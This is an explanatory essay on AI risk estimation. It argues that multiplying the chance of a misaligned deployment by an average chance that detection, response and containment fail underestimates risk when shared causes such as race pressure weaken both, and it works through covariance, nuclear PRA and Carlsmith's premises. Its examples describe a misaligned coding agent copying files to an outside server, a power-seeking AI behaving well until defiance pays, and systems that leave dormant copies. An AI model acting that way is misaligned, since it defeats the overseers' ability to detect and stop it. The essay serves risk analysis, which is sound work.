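# Correlation between misaligned AI deployment and weak downstream defenses in risk estimates

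## How a two-step estimate of AI catastrophe works

An estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is often the product of two probabilities. The first is the probability that somebody deploys a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The second is the probability that such a deployment ends in catastrophe despite any later efforts to stop it. If the first is 10% and the second 20%, the risk is 2%. Nuclear engineers have used a similar method since the 1970s. The multiplication is valid, but an analyst may get the second number wrong by estimating it for ordinary conditions, when misaligned deployments happen mostly in bad ones.

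### Deployment, defenses, catastrophe

A *misaligned deployment* can happen inside the company that built the system as well as outside it. A developer whose AI agents edit its own code and run its own servers has deployed them, even if no customer ever sees them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a possible result, in which people at the company can no longer reliably check, undo or stop the changes that AI systems make to its code, infrastructure and evaluations before serious harm follows. This is a later stage than deployment, and something has to fail between the two.

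For a misaligned deployment to cause catastrophe, the *downstream defenses* must fail. These are all the means of detection, response and containment that can still prevent catastrophe after the deployment. For example, a misaligned coding agent might begin to copy files to an outside server. Detection could be a monitoring program that reads the agent's commands and flags the transfer. Response could be an on-call engineer who sees the alert, revokes the agent's passwords and shuts it down. Containment could be a network split into segments so that the agent cannot get from its own machine to the rest of the company's, which can work even if the engineer doesn't respond.

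Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommend much the same measures: monitoring by people and by AI, emergency plans that are easy to activate, and limits on what a system can affect. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats containment as part of response and adds a further step, "threat neutralization", because a hostile system that is only contained may leave dormant copies and start again once people relax the restrictions. He also holds that response should work even where detection works poorly, though this is a design goal, not a finding, and he concedes that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions.

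*Catastrophe* is the final harm whose probability the analyst wants to estimate, and analysts define it differently. Stix and colleagues distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, for which their example is human extinction. Gruetzemacher uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition affects the second number in the estimate, the chance that a misaligned deployment ends in catastrophe. Because extinction is one kind of great damage, that chance can't be higher for extinction than for great damage in general. Analysts should therefore not take a number estimated under one definition and use it under another.

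### Why analysts stop halfway

Rare disasters leave little data, so risk analysts first estimate the probability of an earlier event, called an *intermediate end state*, that they can estimate better. The classic example is damage to the core of a nuclear reactor.

The two-step estimate uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace PRA to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken coolant pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts from a failure and shows which combinations of smaller failures could cause it.

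The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public guide *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* divides the method into three levels. Level 1 adds up the frequencies of all the accident sequences that end in core damage. Level 2 estimates how often those accidents release radioactivity from the plant. Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries and land contamination. For example, if a hypothetical plant suffers core damage once in 20,000 years of operation, and one in ten of those accidents leads to a large release, then it has a large release once in 200,000 years.

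Core damage is a sensible stopping point. An older NRC fact sheet describes the core as the first physical barrier between the radioactive material and the public, so damage to it means that one line of protection has failed while others may still hold. The path from core damage to a radiation dose is also hard to model. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, an unofficial explainer, gives that difficulty as the reason for dividing risk assessment into three levels. The NRC accordingly treated core damage frequency and containment performance as separate measures in a study of five American plants, first released as a draft in 1987.

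The "one in ten" in the invented example is an important simplification. NRC analysts start Level 2 from the particular accident rather than simply multiplying by a constant, because the containment's response depends on the initial state of its systems.

For AI, misaligned deployment takes the place of core damage:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned deployment) × P(catastrophe | misaligned deployment)

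The vertical bar reads "given". The last factor is the *conditional ratio*, the probability of catastrophe given a misaligned deployment. (The formula covers only catastrophes that pass through a misaligned deployment. A person who uses an obedient AI system to build a weapon belongs in a different calculation.)

The comparison with reactors has limits. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical PRA assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail in advance, which is a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended use. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI system would also work against the people trying to remove it. Such a system might behave well for a long time after deployment, until open defiance was worth the risk, so the intermediate end state could arrive without anyone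 knowing.

### An average and a conditional probability

The AI formula is an instance of the product rule of probability. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and this needs no assumption about how the events relate. There is a shorter version, P(A) × P(B), which holds only if A and B are independent: learning that A happened leaves the probability of B where it was. The two expressions look alike, and a risk model can slide from one to the other without anyone noticing.

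In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, former ExxonMobil engineer Joe Rogero uses a spare tire to explain hidden failures. (The essay gives Rogero's own views.) A driver knows at once when a tire goes flat on the road, but may not find out that the spare is flat until the day it is needed.

In an invented example, owners maintain 800 of 1,000 cars over a year and neglect the other 200. The neglected cars get more punctures because their tires are worn, and their spares are more often flat because nobody checks them. Within each group, punctures and flat spares are independent.

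| | Well-kept cars | Neglected cars | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a puncture | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Chance that the spare is flat | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| Punctures | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Stranded drivers (puncture and flat spare) | 2 | 20 | 22 |

Twenty-two drivers are stranded, but someone who knew only the averages would multiply 8% by 14% and expect about 11. The 14% is correct for all 1,000 spares, but only 80 drivers need theirs, and 22 of those 80 spares (27.5%) are flat. Neglected cars make up a fifth of the fleet but have half of the punctures, so their bad spares count for more among the drivers who need one.

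The figure of 11 is a *product of averages*, the average chance of the first failure times the average chance of the second. It is right only if the two chances are uncorrelated. Here neglect is a *shared cause* that raises both, so the product understates the danger. A shared cause can also make the product overstate the danger. For example, drivers on rough gravel roads may have more punctures and therefore check their spares more often.

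To find the right number, 27.5%, someone has to check the spares of people who already have a flat tire. Even a careful survey of trunks in general would give 14%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, which he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses conditional probabilities to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power over humans. The systems he considers are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. He assigns each of six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

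| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
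| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not give new probabilities for the individual premises, so it is unclear whether he had become more pessimistic about deployment or about its aftermath. Both figures are years old and are used here to show how such a chain works.

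The chain can be read as a two-step estimate by cutting it after premise 3 or premise 4. Cutting after premise 3 gives 20.8% times about 25%, and cutting after premise 4 gives 13.5% times 38%. Misaligned deployment falls somewhere between the two, since premise 3 does not yet include deployment and premise 4 already includes a trillion dollars of damage. His 2021 numbers therefore imply a conditional ratio of very roughly 25% to 38%, though he does not state this range. The total is 5.1% wherever the cut falls, but the ratio is about half again as large with the later cut, so a ratio means little unless the analyst names the intermediate state it is conditional on.

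Carlsmith expects many smaller failures to come first as warnings, so for premise 4 to be true, people must have failed to respond to them adequately. His estimate for premise 5 has to assume that this has happened. He gives humanity better than even odds at that point, since a trillion dollars of damage is far short of total disempowerment, but he also writes that things would be "looking dire". An analyst who asked only how well the world handles technological accidents in general would have missed that reason for pessimism.

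He is not fully confident that he did this correctly. He notes that people who multiply the probabilities of many premises are known to have trouble imagining that the earlier ones are true, so they treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They also avoid very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. As a partial check, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this did much to remove the bias. His total ranges from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values. An error by a factor of two would be small compared with that range, but it would still be worth fixing, because neglecting a correlation biases the estimate in one direction, and repeating the estimate with the same oversight does not cancel the bias.

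### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk assessment procedure for developers, evaluators and regulators. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. For each, they write out step-by-step pathways from a feature of the system to a harm. They then assign the harm one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, in bands of a factor of ten or more, because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be false precision. A spreadsheet combines the two levels into a risk level and keeps the highest one in each group, so that milder scenarios do not lower the result.

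To get the likelihood, assessors break the pathway into conditional steps. The worked formula in the paper concerns misuse:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

If misaligned deployment replaces misuse, the last factor is the conditional ratio. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider dependencies between steps, since one step can change the likelihood of later ones. For complex pathways, they suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how variables influence each other, with conditional probabilities attached. This approach improves on some simpler models in computer security, which Jackson and colleagues say treat their variables as independent or nearly so.

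The instruction is sound, but assessors can use the correct formula without following it. An assessor who pictures an average company on an average day when estimating the last factor will get the wrong number. Because the probability bands are wide, some of these errors do not affect the result, since even a doubled probability may stay in the same band. When team members disagree, the procedure keeps the highest estimate that survives discussion. This generally makes underestimates less likely, but it does not correct this error if everyone on the team has pictured the same average day.

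There are reasons to expect defenses to be weaker or stronger than usual when misaligned AI is deployed. Carlsmith thinks that an adequate response to misaligned systems would probably have to deal with the same factors that produced them: alignment is hard, the incentives to deploy anyway are strong, and many actors could take the risk. He also thinks that serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, which would strengthen defenses before the next failure. The direction of the correlation is therefore open to argument, at least until someone looks at particular causes.

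An analyst who multiplies by an average ratio assumes that the ratio is the same in the circumstances in which misaligned deployments occur. This means assuming that tests of detection, response and containment at AI developers would give the same results where a misaligned system has just gone into use as they would at companies and dates picked at random.

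## How large the error is, and when there is none

If the conditional ratio varies with circumstances, an analyst who multiplies by its average may be off by a few percent or by a factor of several. The error depends on how much the two probabilities vary and whether they rise and fall together.

### Careful and racing developers

Let p be the probability that AI developers deploy a misaligned system, and q the probability that the downstream defenses then fail. Suppose that developers work in one of two *cases*, which are sets of circumstances within which an analyst can treat p and q as unrelated. In the careful case, which has 80% of the weight, developers rarely deploy a misaligned system and usually stop it if they do. In the racing case, which has the other 20%, they compete to release first, so they have less time both to test a system and to prepare for its failure. All the numbers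 are invented.

| | Careful | Racing | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| p, misaligned deployment | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| q, defenses fail | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| p × q, catastrophe | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.0244 |

The arithmetic is the same whether the weights represent shares of developers or an analyst's confidence about which kind of world she is in.

The product of averages is 0.048 × 0.16 = 0.0077. The true risk is 0.0244, 3.2 times as high. The racing case has only a fifth of the weight but contributes 0.04 of the 0.048 in the second row. This means 83% of misaligned deployments happen in the racing case, where defenses fail 60% of the time. The correct conditional ratio is 0.0244 / 0.048 = 0.51, but an analyst who surveyed the defenses of all developers would have found 0.16.

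### The covariance formula

Let E[p] be the weighted average of p over the cases, and define E[q] the same way. Within a case, the chance of both failures is p × q, so the overall risk is the weighted average of that product, E[pq].

Now write each probability as its average plus a deviation:

p = E[p] + a

q = E[q] + b

Multiplying these gives four terms:

pq = E[p]E[q] + E[p]b + E[q]a + ab

Deviations from an average always average out to zero, so the two middle terms vanish when we average over the cases. What remains is

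E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + E[ab]

The last term, the average product of the deviations, is the *covariance* of p and q:

risk = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p,q)

In the example, the careful case is below average on both counts (a = −0.038, b = −0.11) and the racing case is above average on both (a = 0.152, b = 0.44). The product ab is positive in both cases, and its weighted average is 0.0167. Adding this to 0.0077 gives 0.0244.

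Dividing the risk by E[p] gives the correct ratio:

E[pq] / E[p] = E[q] + Cov(p,q) / E[p]

Here the ratio is 0.16 + 0.35 = 0.51. More than two thirds of it comes from the covariance, which an analyst who looks only at the defenses will miss.

To find out how many times too low the product of averages is, divide the risk by E[p]E[q] instead. It helps to express the covariance through the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, and the *coefficient of variation* (CV), which is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean:

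correction factor = 1 + r × CV(p) × CV(q)

In the example, CV(p) is 1.58 and CV(q) is 1.375. The correlation is exactly 1, because it can only be 1 or −1 when there are just two cases and both probabilities differ between them. So the factor is 1 + 1.58 × 1.375 = 3.2. With many kinds of developer, the correlation would usually be weaker. At r = 0.5, the same CVs would give a factor of 2.1.

The error is large only if p and q both vary widely. If each has a standard deviation of half its mean, and r is 0.5, the factor is 1.125, and estimates of AI risk are not accurate to within 12%. But the chance of misaligned deployment could plausibly differ between developers by a factor of ten or more, and then even a moderate correlation with weak defenses matters.

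Nuclear engineers call a version of this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises when an analyst estimates the failure rates of several similar components from the same data, so any error in the data affects all the estimates. Suppose two identical valves have the same failure rate, which the analyst thinks is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. Squaring the average rate of 5% gives a 0.25% chance that both valves fail. The correct figure is the average of the two squared rates, 0.01% and 0.81%, which is 0.41%. The valves may be physically unrelated, and the correlation comes only from the analyst's uncertainty about the rate they share.

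A 2013 draft of NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* warns that ignoring this correlation makes the calculated average risk too low, by an amount that varies from case to case. It adds that analysts of large models discard combinations of failures whose frequency falls below a cutoff, and if they have ignored the correlation, they may discard some that belong in the model. An AI risk analyst who dropped every scenario under 1% would drop the running example if they ignored the correlation (0.77%) but keep it if they included the correlation (2.4%).

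Simulation alone doesn't fix this error. Deng (2018) describes a common observation in nuclear risk modeling, that a simulation without the state-of-knowledge correlation gives about the same average as a calculation using the average inputs. So an analyst who draws p and q separately from wide ranges will get about the product of their averages, even with a million draws.

### When the error is small, absent or reversed

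The correction factor has a ceiling. Since q is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so p × q can't exceed p in any case, and E[pq] can't exceed E[p]. Dividing both by E[p]E[q] gives

correction factor ≤ 1 / E[q]

In the running example the ceiling is 1/0.16, or 6.25. The factor would reach it only if the defenses were certain to fail wherever a misaligned deployment was possible. An analyst who already expects the defenses to fail 80% of the time can be too low by a factor of 1.25 at most. One who expects them to fail 1% of the time could be too low by a factor of 100. So the correlation matters most to people who are optimistic about detection, response and containment. (The same argument with p and q swapped gives a second ceiling of 1/E[p], so there is also little to correct if misaligned deployment is nearly certain.)

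This limits how much the error could affect Carlsmith's 2021 estimate. His premises imply a conditional ratio of roughly 25% to 38%. Even if he had completely failed to imagine the earlier premises being true when he estimated the later ones, the true ratio could not exceed 100%. Correcting it could therefore multiply his total by at most 2.6 to 4, depending on where the chain of premises is divided.

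The next table keeps p as it was (0.01 for careful developers, 0.20 for racing ones) and changes only the defenses.

| q, careful | q, racing | Average q | Correct ratio | True risk | True risk ÷ product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.0244 | 3.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.0416 | 1.2 |
| 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.0077 | 1.0 |
| 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.065 | 0.0031 | 0.41 |

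When the defenses fail 70% and 90% of the time in the two cases, the risk is the highest in the table, but the product of averages is nearly right. When the defenses are equally good in both cases, the product is exact, however much p varies. It is also exact if p is constant and only q varies, or if both vary but are uncorrelated.

In the bottom row the covariance is negative, because the developers most likely to deploy a misaligned system also have the best defenses. The product of the averages is about two and a half times the true risk. An analyst who knew only that p averages 0.048 and q averages 0.16 could not tell this case from the top row, where the risk is eight times as high.

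### Splitting the defenses into parts

Estimating detection, response and containment separately makes the result worse if the analyst uses averages, even though it seems more careful. Suppose a catastrophe requires all three to fail, and that within each case they fail independently.

| | Careful | Racing | Average | Given that everything above it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned deployment | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
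| Detection fails | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Response fails | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Containment fails | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Product of the column | 0.0005 | 0.12 | 0.0049 | 0.0243 |

These are the same defenses as before, so multiplying their three failure probabilities gives 0.05 in the careful case and about 0.60 in the racing case. The total is 0.0243 instead of 0.0244 only because 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.83 is slightly under 0.6. But multiplying the four averages gives 0.0049, which is about one fifth of the true figure, compared with about a third in the two-number version.

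The extra loss comes from the correlation among the defenses. Their average failure rates multiply to 0.10, but all three fail together in 16% of circumstances, so the analyst has underestimated the average q even before considering when deployments happen. Adding a fourth defense that also fails more often under racing would widen the gap, while adding one that works equally well in both cases would leave it unchanged.

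The last column shows what the analyst should have estimated. Each failure makes it more likely that the developer is racing. The probability is 20% at the start, 83% after a misaligned deployment, 91% after detection also fails, and 95% after response fails too. Containment's average performance across the industry therefore hardly matters, because almost all the developers who reach that stage are racing.

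### Two different mistakes

The two-step product is exact when it uses the right conditional ratio. Multiplying 0.048 by 0.51 gives the true risk of 0.0244, and no further adjustment for the correlation is needed. An analyst who also applied the correction factor of 3.2 would count the correlation twice.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the same identity one stage later, where a civilization-scale catastrophe either does or doesn't lead to a permanent loss such as extinction. Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment would require assuming that these outcomes are independent. The paper does not assume this, because the outcomes can overlap and share causes.

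The mistake described so far is using an average ratio, 0.16, where the calculation needs the conditional ratio, 0.51. An analyst can make a different mistake with the correct ratio by applying it to a particular developer or to a world that has changed.

When the type of developer is known, the right ratio is the one for that type. For a developer known to be careful, the true risk is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Multiplying its p by the overall ratio of 0.51 gives 0.0051, ten times too much, because that ratio describes a mix of deployments in which racing developers dominate. Even the "wrong" average of 0.16 would come closer. For a racing developer, the overall ratio gives a slight underestimate, 0.10 instead of 0.12.

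The ratio also changes when conditions change. Suppose a new testing method halves misaligned deployments among careful developers, from 0.01 to 0.005, and racing developers don't adopt it. Overall deployments fall by about 8%, from 0.048 to 0.044. Risk falls by less than 1%, from 0.0244 to 0.0242, because most of the deployments the method prevented would have ended harmlessly. The correct ratio is now 0.55, so an analyst who kept it at 0.51 would wrongly report that risk had also fallen by 8%. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about recovery from catastrophes. A measure that mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes can make the remaining ones look worse on average while total risk falls, so they recommend comparing the joint probabilities rather than the ratios alone.

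### The multiple stage fallacy

People have long argued about whether to estimate risks in stages at all. In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or 1 in 64 overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers he would then have had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chances at 75%.

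Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on an explanatory website, uses the episode to illustrate an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had named. The entry accepts that 2% might have been a reasonable forecast in 2015 but objects to the last two 50% figures, because a Trump who had won the first four stages would almost certainly be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind. Silver should have estimated the later stages for that candidate. This is the last column of the table above. Passing each stage is evidence about a hidden condition that also affects the remaining stages.

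Arbital also lists the two biases that Carlsmith acknowledges in his report, updating too little on imagined events and avoiding extreme probabilities. It adds that people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the charge to AI risk in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that if an author tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the answer drifts toward 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that the format had produced most of it. He also argued for extreme probabilities on the later steps, because a world where the first few surprising steps have come true probably contains "some underlying force" that links them all.

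Soares put the chance of catastrophe at 77% using Carlsmith's three-premise version and 69% using the six-premise version. He had predicted that the longer list would give the lower number. This is weak evidence, since he chose the figures quickly and knew which result he expected. But if his own account is right, even someone on guard against the bias doesn't avoid it completely.

The defenders correctly reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is valid however many stages there are. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work an "egregious example" of the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional from the start. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society had not collapsed first. He conceded that it's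 hard to update far enough on imagined events, and that an early version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman also observed that two bad examples don't show that a method is bad in general, and offered a case where he thinks it works well. Businesses estimate what share of people will buy something by multiplying the rates at which people get through each step of the process. His example is a good one, but businesses can measure these rates directly. A shop that measures how many people pay after filling a basket counts only people who have filled one, so its rates are already conditional on the earlier steps. For AI risk, nobody has a record of how containment performed after a long series of misaligned deployments that people failed to detect.

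Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims really do require many things to happen, and that breaking them into stages reveals this. For example, the chance of being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery, should be tiny. Where a hidden factor links the stages, he thought the analyst should make it an explicit premise. If Trump's talent as a campaigner decides the nomination, the analyst would estimate how likely he is to have that talent and allow for the possibility that he wins without it. The careful and racing cases handle a hidden factor in the same way, because the total adds up the catastrophes that happen under each.

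The two men differed more about how strong such factors are. Carlsmith suggested the speed of AI progress and general civilizational incompetence as candidates. But he saw little connection in the world between how hard alignment is and how well society responds, and thought the better candidates were facts about whom to believe. For example, if Yudkowsky turns out to be right about the early stages, people should trust him more about the later ones. The covariance formula covers both kinds of link, just as it covers valves that are correlated only in the analyst's mind. But an analyst should treat the two kinds differently, because no safety measure can weaken a correlation that comes from the analyst's own ignorance.

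A staged estimate can be several times lower than a direct estimate of the same risk. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reported the probabilities that a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave his six premises. Their medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median for all six being true was 1%, about five times as high.

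We'd expect a gap of that size if forecasters who gave high answers on one premise tended to give high answers on the others, because multiplying the group's typical answers ignores that pattern. But the gap isn't a clean measurement of the pattern, because the covariance formula applies to means, and the product of several medians can differ from the median of the products even when the answers are unrelated. Someone who combines forecasts can avoid part of the problem by multiplying each person's numbers before averaging the results. That preserves the correlation across forecasters' answers, but it doesn't help if each forecaster has neglected the correlation in the world.

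A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog later estimated a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training then fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the systems are able to take over. He knew about the multiple stage fallacy and denied committing it, saying he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the ones before. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies that telling yourself you are conditioning doesn't mean you are. It especially objects to his "outside view" of each step, a general impression of how uncertain such things are, because that impression isn't about the specific world in which the earlier steps have already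 gone wrong.

The same essay shows that splitting an estimate into stages can also raise it. Someone who gives humanity a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years ends up with a 63% chance of doom. The number of stages therefore doesn't determine the direction of the error, which depends a lot on which outcome the author breaks into stages.

A two-step estimate largely avoids the complaint about long lists, since two moderate probabilities don't multiply to something tiny, but the complaint about updating still applies. The last two of Bentham's Bulldog's stages give a conditional probability of 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Whether that is too low depends mostly on his 60% chance of a shutdown after a near miss. That could be a fair guess for governments and companies in general but too high for those that have just let two rounds of alignment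 work fail.

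## Which shared causes to include, and which way each one pushes

Many conditions make a misaligned deployment more likely, and many weaken detection, response or containment. An analyst has to work out which are shared causes and whether each makes the product of averages too low or too high.

### The two-path test

An estimator can test each candidate cause by tracing one path from it to the deployment of a misaligned system and a separate path to each defense. Each path should be a chain of events in somebody's work, such as "the release date moves up two weeks, so the testers skip their longest test, so they miss a flaw." "Bad management leads to bad outcomes" is too vague to count as a path. The cause belongs in the estimate only if there is a believable path to deployment and another to at least one defense.

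A cause that affects only the chance of a misaligned deployment, or only the defenses, can still matter for the total risk. For example, a corrupted training dataset might double the chance of a misaligned deployment, but if it doesn't affect the on-call engineer or the network, the analyst can average over it without losing accuracy. The same is true of a shortage of network engineers that weakens containment but doesn't affect releases.

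The next step is to note the direction of each path. A cause can weaken detection and strengthen containment, so a single judgment about the defenses may hide two effects that partly cancel. The direction of the path to deployment can also be uncertain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), an economic model of competing developers, finds that cheaper computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. An analyst who lists cheap computing as a shared cause has to determine which improves faster before assigning a direction.

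*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly rates how likely several pathways from regional wars are to raise the number of attempted terrorist attacks, their success rate and their severity. It rates fighters who carry military skills and technology out of a war zone as "highly likely" to make attacks succeed more often but "unlikely" to make them more frequent. It rates AI help with planning as likely to do both. Only the planning pathway would clearly pass a two-path test. The ratings express confidence in the direction of an effect but don't estimate its size, which is a sensible start when nobody has measured it.

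The same paper warns against counting one trend twice when it appears in two pathways. This could happen with race pressure and weak safety culture. If a company ignores warnings because it is racing, the analyst has already counted its weak culture as part of the effect of race pressure. Culture deserves its own entry only to the extent that it differs between companies under equal pressure.

### Race pressure

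*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of how racing leads to a dangerous first release. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can still win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

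Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same s. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

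s = µ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

So teams take fewer precautions when there are more competitors or more enmity between them, and more precautions when skill matters more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two other versions, one where each team knows its own capability and one where every team knows everybody's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

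| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With two teams, halving the enmity lowers the 33% to 19% and the 42% to 23%. Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Extra teams usually raise the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only low-skill teams take risks, and they rarely win when there are many teams.

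A more recent model supports the result about the number of labs but complicates the one about information. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that more labs make each lab race harder, assuming that the total hazard at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs. But if every lab published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they decided jointly. The two models concern different kinds of information. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that skimps on safety still pulls ahead even when all the teams know each other's capabilities. In Gan's, a lab can't pull ahead because its rivals get whatever it discovers. Real publication falls between the two because it is delayed and incomplete.

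The 2013 model ends when the first AI succeeds or fails. It covers only the path to deployment and leaves out monitoring, response teams and off switches, so it can't show that racing weakens the downstream defenses. An analyst would need separate evidence of that effect to count racing as a shared cause.

There is also a good argument that competition weakens defenses after release. Monitoring takes staff and computing power that could go into the next system, and rivals can catch up while a developer's system is offline. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider shutdown, but their payoffs extend to it easily. Suppose a developer concludes from an alert that its new system will cause a disaster with probability d. Leaving the system running is worth 1 − d. Shutting it down lets a rival win, which is worth 1 − e if the rival's system is safe, where e is the developer's enmity towards the rival.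 The developer therefore shuts down only if d is greater than e. At an enmity of 0.5 it accepts up to a 50% chance of disaster, and at an enmity of 1 it never shuts down. If the rival's system might fail too, the developer accepts an even higher risk. This follows from the assumed payoffs and isn't evidence about how companies behave, but it shows why the motive to cut safety before a release would remain afterwards.

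Time also links misaligned deployment to weak defenses. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces both the danger of training a stronger system and the danger of having one in use. In his illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule would stretch this to 69 months, so the racing labs reach each level of capability with much less safety knowledge, even though Gan fixes safety's share of computing power at 5%. But he uses a single rate for catastrophe as a whole, so an analyst can't use his results to work out how much of the extra danger comes from weaker defenses.

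*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of lessons from industrial disasters, describes "permanent rush cultures" in which managers make up for delays by cutting safety margins and other careful work, with examples from both maintenance and design. This is the best support here for the claim that rushing also weakens the defenses, because a containment system that nobody maintains can fail when it is needed. The paper draws this general pattern from past accidents and doesn't measure how often it occurs at AI companies. Kroll, Smart and colleagues also reject existential risk from hypothetical future AI, so they would probably object to this use of their work.

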